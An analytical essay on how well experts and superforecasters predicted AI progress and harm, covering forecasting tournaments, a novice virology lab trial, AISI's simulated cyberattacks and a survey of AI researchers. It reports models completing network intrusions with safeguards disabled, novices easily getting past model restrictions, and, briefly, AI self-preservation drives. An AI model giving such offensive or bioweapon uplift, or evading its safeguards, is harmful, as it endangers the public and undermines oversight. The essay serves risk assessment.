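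The experts' lead on the AI questions may reflect enthusiasm for their own subject rather than insight. In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less wrong in AI but more wrong in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

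The superforecasters' caution about AI was not necessarily sensible. They gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened, and their forecast of training costs was further off than the experts'. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A policymaker who has only a superforecaster's estimate of when AI will gain a capability should probably assume that it will happen sooner, although four related questions aren't enough to estimate how much sooner.

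### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The organisers had hoped the scores would show whose view of the long run to trust, but they gave little help. If the most accurate participants had mostly put the chance of AI catastrophe near 12%, there would have been more reason to worry than if they had mostly put it near 2%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy with estimates of several long-run risks, it found only small correlations, none of them statistically significant.

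The result rules out a relationship strong enough for a committee to choose its adviser on catastrophe from a ranking of forecasters' scores, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one. Even with all 169 participants included, the sample is too small to exclude a correlation of about 0.15 in either direction. Scores from 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

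A year before the scoring, Karger predicted this outcome and explained why to Rodriguez and Harris. He had found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made very similar short-run forecasts. Two people who both expect a test score of 60% next year will be scored as equally accurate on that question, even if one thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 0.1%. He also observed that the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so it is hard to tell from the early years which one we are on.

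People who were better at guessing others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. If this skill, which reciprocal scoring measures, indicates good judgement, the pattern supports the superforecasters' lower numbers. I would not rely heavily on this, because the people who were best at predicting a group's forecasts often belonged to that group.

Karger advises policymakers to test a decision against both groups' forecasts, which differ by a factor of six. Matt Clancy did this in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which asks whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. He treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available but says they may be wrong, and his results changed a great deal depending on which group he used. In other cases the choice won't matter. A programme that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a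 tenth removes 1.2 percentage points of risk on the experts' figure and 0.2 on the superforecasters'. If the programme is worth its cost at 0.2, the government can go ahead without deciding which group is right.

The two groups agreed more about which risks to prioritise than about how likely those risks were. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

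### A monthly panel on AI

The tournament took place before ChatGPT was released, and its next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts about AI every month. The panel has more than 300 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. There is no separate category for security specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, many of whom had been unusually engaged participants in earlier studies. The institute weights the public's answers to match the American population, but weighting by age or education can't correct for that unusual engagement.

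In the first three rounds, the public expected less AI progress than the experts did in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For example, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the public's figure was 10%. For self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips, the experts' figure was 20% and the public's was 12%.

Pew's surveys found the public much more pessimistic about AI than experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel showed a gap in the same direction. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public also expected AI to improve more slowly than experts did, which suggests that its worry doesn't come from overestimating how fast AI is improving.

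That survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the longest software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

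The experts had predicted a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months. A single model exceeded that forecast, and one model on one measure is a small sample, but the experts' forecast in an earlier round had also been too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

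These two comparisons are the nearest thing so far to a scoring of the panel. Its superforecasters no longer look like the sceptics of 2022. They expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037. They also expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work, by 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Those last two dates assume that most panellists will agree it exists before 2100. This type of wording led the institute to misdescribe an earlier result as a probability.

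### From AI progress to harm

Most of these questions are about what AI will be able to do or how widely people will use it. Judging a threat scenario also requires predicting what follows, and the tournament shows that forecasters can roughly agree about AI's progress but disagree widely about its effects. Experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, a modest difference for a forecast of that length. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance.

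A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened, separates the two judgements. If C is a new AI capability and H is a serious harm that can't happen without it, then:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C)

Suppose Anna is confident that AI will soon be able to run a cyberattack from start to finish, but thinks defenders will cope. She puts the chance of the capability arriving at 90% and the chance of harm if it does at 1%, so her overall estimate of harm is 0.9%. Ben puts these chances at 50% and 10%, so his overall estimate is 5%. If the capability then arrives, Anna's forecast of it was more accurate than Ben's. But her estimate of harm rises only to 1%, while his doubles to 10%. They now disagree more about the harm, and Anna's better score on the capability doesn't show which of them is right about the defenders.

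A survey after the tournament found a similar pattern when it asked superforecasters and experts to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%, respectively. The same respondents had earlier given medians of 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but most of the relative gap remained when both groups assumed the technology would exist.

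One of the panel's recent rounds covered security and geopolitics. Its questions should eventually make a better test than programming scores, provided that they cover harm as well as policy and capability. The most informative design would pair a question about capability with one about harm. For example, forecasters would predict whether AI will pass a particular hacking test by the end of 2027, then estimate the number of ransomware victims in 2028 twice, once assuming that it passes and once assuming that it doesn't. Only one of the two estimates in each pair could be scored, but after a few dozen pairs researchers could distinguish skill at predicting AI from skill at predicting what people do with it.

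## Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk checked against an experiment

Biology is the field where researchers have come closest to pairing questions about AI capability with questions about harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 biosecurity study, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that AI had a particular capability by early 2026. Another panel later predicted the results of a laboratory trial, so some forecasts in this field can now be checked against actual results.

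### How capabilities and safeguards moved the forecasts

The experts included professors at leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 78% had a doctorate. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five virology teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written troubleshooting test.

The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies and governments also took precautions. AI developers would stop users from bypassing their models' safeguards, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Nobody has tested that estimate, which assumes that companies carry out the precautions.

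The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' answers as similar to the experts', although its summary gives separate medians only for the experts. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower estimates of biological risk than the specialists did. The gap may have narrowed because the event being forecast was less extreme. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is much closer to past outbreaks than one that kills a tenth of humanity.

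Some of the experts' answers seem inconsistent. AI that lets half of all non-experts make live influenza seems far more alarming than AI that does well on a written test, yet the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% with the influenza capability and 1.5% with the test result. One possible defence is that a model as good as top virologists would also help trained people, who are much closer to being able to cause an epidemic. But the experts forecast increases of about the same size for some of the other capabilities. They may have believed generally that better AI makes an epidemic several times more likely, without distinguishing much between capabilities. If so, the direction of the change they forecast is more reliable than its size.

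### A threshold that AI had already passed

OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team on the virology test by April 2025, years earlier than most participants expected. A co-author of the laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities by then, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

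The risk forecasts also imply that participants did not expect this so soon. If C is AI passing the test by early 2026 and H is the epidemic, then:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + P(not C) × P(H given not C)

Someone who puts the probability of an epidemic at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% given the new capability, can't consistently put the probability of that capability above 20%. At 20%, epidemics with the capability account for the full 0.3% (20% × 1.5%), which leaves no chance of an epidemic without it. A group's medians can come from different people, so this is only a rough check.

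That person should raise their estimate to about 1.5% after learning that AI had passed the test. Forecasters do not seem to have done this. The 77 members of the institute's next panel answered after o3's result was public, and their median estimate for a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels had different mixes of people and some members may have expected better safeguards. Still, a government that had planned to act on the 1.5% figure would have found little evidence that forecasters believed it after AI passed the test.

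Another approach ties the risk to something a laboratory can measure. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also gives significant help with planning an attack. Such AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimate is very uncertain, but an experiment could at least show whether AI gives undergraduates anything like that much help.

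### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen conversations for dangerous content.

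All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models. They then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no method, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also lists the success rates for each task:

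| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

These results don't rule out an effect of AI. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

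The evidence for a modest benefit on smaller steps is better. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI managed this task, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a difference that chance would not easily produce. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped a little, and it is unlikely to have tripled the success rate.

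### The forecasts beside the results

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists what share of each group in the experiment would complete the core tasks. The table shows their median answers.

| | Number of people | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 16% | 8% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
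| Virologists | 17 | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Trial result | 153 | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The superforecasters were almost right about people without AI. They predicted that 8% would succeed, or about six of the 76 participants, and five did. Their 16% forecast for people with AI was clearly too high, since only four of 77 succeeded. If the true success rate had been 16%, a group of that size would have had four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time. The trial was too small to measure AI's effect precisely, but large enough to show that every group's median forecast for novices with AI was too high.

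It is less certain that superforecasters are better at this than experts. The institute compared the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, whose median forecasts were 40% with AI and 20% without it. The p-values for the differences were 0.239 with AI and 0.727 without it. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were alike, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The comparison between the virologists and everyone else came closer to that threshold, with p-values of 0.065 with AI and 0.179 without it.

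These were t-tests, which compare averages, so a few very high answers can hide a difference between medians. The institute therefore also redrew its samples many times at random from the actual answers (bootstrapping). In more than 75% of the redraws, the superforecasters' medians were the lowest and the virologists' the highest. The institute calls this ordering robust, which seems too strong because the order could have changed in nearly a quarter of the redraws.

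Individual scores give a stronger hint about virologists. The institute scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If group membership made no difference to accuracy, all 17 virologists would miss the top 15 only about 1.5% of the time. However, the institute chose the cut-off of 15 arbitrarily. Because all the questions concerned one trial, anyone who expected novices to struggle would also have done well on most of them, so the scores may reflect one good guess more than a general skill.

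The ranking also depends on whether a policymaker wants to know novices' success rate or how much AI raises it. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimates a 1.3-fold effect on the core tasks, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices can do, but their medians fit AI's estimated effect at least as well as the superforecasters' did. This comparison is rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the ratio that a typical virologist had in mind.

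### Why knowing a task can mislead about novices

The virologists knew the tasks best, but the institute asked about people who had never done them. Virologists' idea of a beginner probably comes from students whose supervisors give them a working method and catch their mistakes. Virologists seldom watch someone learn the subject alone for eight weeks, so they lacked the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for trusting an expert's intuition.

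People who have done something for years may also forget how much of it they had to learn. The trial's designers made this mistake even after consulting experts and running pilot tests. So few participants passed the warm-up exercise in handling liquids that the designers introduced an easier standard on the second day to let people move on. But they overestimated how hard it would be to grow cells, which more than half of the participants managed without AI. Biologists usually learn that skill from a mentor, and the designers had expected it to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice that written instructions don't convey.

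Some forecasters may also have judged the three tasks one by one and failed to work out how rarely a person would complete them all. Without AI, the success rates for the core tasks were 55%, 18% and 12%. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, the share completing all three would have been:

0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%

The actual share of participants completing all three tasks was 6.6%, because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks, and participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus. But that share cannot exceed the share completing the hardest task, which was 12%. A virologist who forecast 30% must therefore have either expected at least 30% of novices to complete the hardest task or overlooked this limit.

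These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them. To find out whether expertise itself causes the error, researchers could put the same forecasting questions to virologists who regularly teach beginners and to virologists who don't. If the teachers were more accurate, a committee should look for both people who have mastered the technique and people who have watched novices work.

### How the result changed estimates of the risk

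Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters, now knowing the trial's result, again estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

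A small change is reasonable, because a trial of novices concerns only part of the risk. The outbreak could be an accident or an attack, and trained scientists could cause it without help from AI. The forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus more than their estimates of outbreak risk.

In the first survey, the most accurate forecasters again disagreed about the risk nearly as much as forecasters overall. The middle half of all forecasters gave risks from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and the middle half of the most accurate gave risks from 0.01% to 0.725%. Estimates were much closer together in the second survey, which the institute describes as greater consensus. But the participants had seen one another's forecasts by then, and people can move towards the group without becoming more accurate.

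The institute also asked the forecasters how they would react to a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.3% if AI still made no large difference, 0.7% if 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks, and 1.3% if half of the people with AI did.

In the July 2025 study, by contrast, the experts' estimate was five times higher when they imagined a good result on a written virology test. Laboratory success is more direct evidence than a written test that AI can help someone make a virus, so it should change forecasts more. The two panels had different members, and the experts may have taken the written test as a sign that AI would help skilled attackers too. Still, a government that sets a trigger for new rules could get very different advice depending on which kind of result it asks forecasters to imagine.

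### Novices working at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference to novices' performance on computer-based tasks than on hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on problems from eight computer-based tests. Ten participants had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. They typically completed one task each, and the longest took up to 13 hours.

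AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22% without AI. The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

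The novices often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology, models scored 49% by themselves, novices using them scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The novices also judged their own answers poorly. People who were completely confident averaged about 45% with AI and about 35% without it.

Both studies appeared in February 2026 and used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain why the effect was so much larger on computer-based tasks. Much of the difference is probably due to the type of work. Someone answering a written question can copy the model's answer, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure and recognise when it is going wrong. Participants in both halves of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource,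 above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach these skills better than reading text.

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI may be making specialist expertise and tacit knowledge less of a barrier to making biological weapons. Their results support the point about expertise, at least on written problems, but can't support the point about tacit knowledge because nobody handled any biological material. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, acknowledges that people would still have to put what they learned into practice.

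The study's findings on safeguards are more worrying. Of the novices using AI, 89.6% gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' restrictions. Some may have had difficulties they didn't mention, but the result is still a reason to doubt that the protections of mid-2025 would have reduced the risk to 0.4%, the experts' estimate for a world with effective measures against evasion and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

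### What later models could change

Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the results mostly reflect older models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

Better models could remove some of the participants' difficulties. In the DNA assembly task, the AI systems often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A more accurate model would directly help with these errors. It might do less for a person who can't tell by eye whether cells are healthy, unless it can also show them what to look for.

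Users could also improve. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less confident that it helped, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Surveying only the people without AI would have given an exaggerated picture of its usefulness.

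The trial could also have overestimated what a novice could do outside it. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the work into tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and complete the whole process, but might have more than eight weeks and stronger motivation than a student paid by the hour. The net effect of these differences is unknown. The trial can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have more of the necessary skill and can more easily spot a wrong answer.

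Repeating the trial would resolve some of this uncertainty. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check the results of written tests of new models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology test. Finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its own trial.

After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in one in 2030. For 2030, three-quarters of them predicted 15% or less. These forecasts may be a sensible correction, or they may follow the last result too closely. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would pass written tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, so raising every forecast about AI would correct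 the first error but worsen the second.

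## What knowledge links a technical development to a security consequence

The forecasters' errors about written tests and about novices in a laboratory concern different links in the argument from a technical development to a security consequence. Understanding each link takes a different kind of knowledge, and a person can understand one well and another badly. The table lists the links for harm that an attacker causes with AI's help.

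| Question | Knowledge needed | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| What does a test result show about the model? | How the test works, which version took it, and with what tools and computing budget | People who build and run AI tests |
| Does the result carry over to real conditions? | How real networks or laboratories differ from the test | Security engineers, working biologists, people who train beginners |
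| Would an attacker want the capability, and use it? | Attackers' aims, habits, resources and existing methods | Police, intelligence analysts, incident investigators, historians of weapons programmes |
| How would defenders respond? | Which defences exist and how fast they can change | Company security teams, public health officials, firms that screen DNA orders |
| How large would the harm be? | How damage spreads and how victims recover | Epidemiologists, insurers, economists, operators of power and water systems |

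### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated cyberattacks in 2026 that illustrate the first two questions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of them, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on an imitation company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

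AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It then built a harder network called Zero Energy and reported in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had solved it. The run counts for that test come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

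| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Readers need some specialist knowledge just to understand what these numbers show about the models. In the spring, people argued about whether Mythos Preview was really better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of the disagreement to the existence of two versions of Mythos Preview. Some people cited tests of the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to selected customers was much stronger.

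A success rate measured over ten attempts can differ greatly from the true rate by chance. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). Even a model that succeeds 12 times in 12 could have a true rate as low as 74%.

People who know the tests well can still be wrong about what models will do next. AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test the first time AISI used it.

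Whether the results carry over to real conditions depends on what the tests leave out. The test called The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

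Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route through the network, which removed one objection to the earlier test. It still had no human defence team, and AISI switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details, so the result shows little about whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

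Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Zero Energy is probably an easier target than a bank whose staff watch its systems all night, but a harder one than a small firm running ten-year-old software, so whether the result carries over depends on the organisation.

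Engadget reports that the centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. That would include the centre's own May 2025 judgement that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

### What people achieved with earlier models

A model's score can differ a good deal from what a person achieves with its help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking exercises, half of them with AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

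Aguirre and colleagues generally found no statistically significant effect of AI on whether people completed a whole attack. Almost everybody failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which the researchers interpret as AI helping people get started and keep going. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request.

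This trial and the December result can both be right. The trial measured people using 2025 models as assistants, with safeguards on. In the Zero Energy test, later models did the whole job themselves, with safeguards off. If a model no longer needs a skilled user, a trial of how much it helps unskilled users will understate the danger. A person would still have to obtain such a model, get around its restrictions and find a way into the target.

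### Attackers, defenders and losses

Knowledge of AI is little help in judging whether criminals would use it. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so the price of computing would hardly deter a ransomware group. But a group that already makes money with stolen passwords may see no reason to change its methods. Someone who investigates these groups can say how quickly they have adopted new tools in the past.

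Attackers may also have to wait for a capable model that they can run without restrictions. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. It later found smaller gaps, though it warns that these gaps don't show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps.

Defenders can greatly reduce the damage from a new AI capability. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give an illustrative estimate of $67.9 billion in extra yearly damage if the public had access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and AI gave defenders no help. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, where they think defenders already use AI most effectively. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the damage from these crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

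Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of these inputs by judgement. Even the existing level of harm is uncertain. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024. A reader could reasonably describe cybercrime as a $17 billion problem or a $500 billion one, depending on whether they count unreported losses, the cost of responding and spending on defence.

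Estimates about cyberattacks can be checked against breach reports and tests on real systems, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the number of attempts, the success rate and the death toll are all hypothetical for sophisticated biological attacks.

### Whether AI researchers know the arguments about AI risk

When the threat is an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes, there may be no human attacker, so the question about motive becomes what the system would try to do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, who seem the obvious people to ask, and found that many didn't know the basic terms of the subject.

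Among respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth held both views. These views are compatible, since a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

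Field found that people who were less familiar with terms such as "instrumental convergence" were more likely to call AI risks overstated, and suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation for that term was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read the research and learn its terms. The survey measured familiarity and opinion at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

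A handful of respondents may have produced much of the correlation. AI safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, at most about ten people, and most came from an AI safety fellowship. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. The difference between the two groups would then produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity and agreement were uncorrelated within each group.

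Field also ran a small experiment that gives more direct evidence on whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the warnings had much the same effect as the article. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the warnings should have changed more minds. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued after reading, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

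People can also have thought of an idea without knowing the term for it. Only 21% of respondents claimed to know a fair amount about the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

The survey had a response rate of about 10%, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to answer, so the true share who don't know the terms may be higher. The results support the limited conclusion that AI researchers haven't necessarily studied how AI might escape control. Conversely, the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about machine learning methods. A committee would do better to ask witnesses what they have read or tested on the specific question than to rely on the label "AI expert".

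### What earlier weapons assessments got wrong

Analysts of biological weapons have long had to judge what a published discovery would let an attacker do. Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argue that assessments often went wrong by equating access to information and materials with the ability to use them.

One of Vogel's cases is the poliovirus that researchers in New York State built from its published genetic sequence in 2002. Many commentators concluded that terrorists could do the same by following their paper. Vogel interviewed the researchers and found that the work relied on skills the paper didn't convey, including how to make one preparation that even trained members of the laboratory often got wrong.

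Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that written procedures were not enough even inside state programmes. When the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff had procedures from an existing plant but still needed years of adjustment and help from people who had done the work elsewhere. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed people with the nerve gas sarin in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of this to secrecy and poor management, which stopped people from learning from one another.

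These cases can't show how often an attacker with good information would fail, because there are few of them and a failed programme usually has several possible causes. The Soviet Union did eventually succeed on a large scale. The cases do show that an assessment needs evidence about documents and equipment, and also evidence about people and organisations, which someone who only knows the science can seldom provide.

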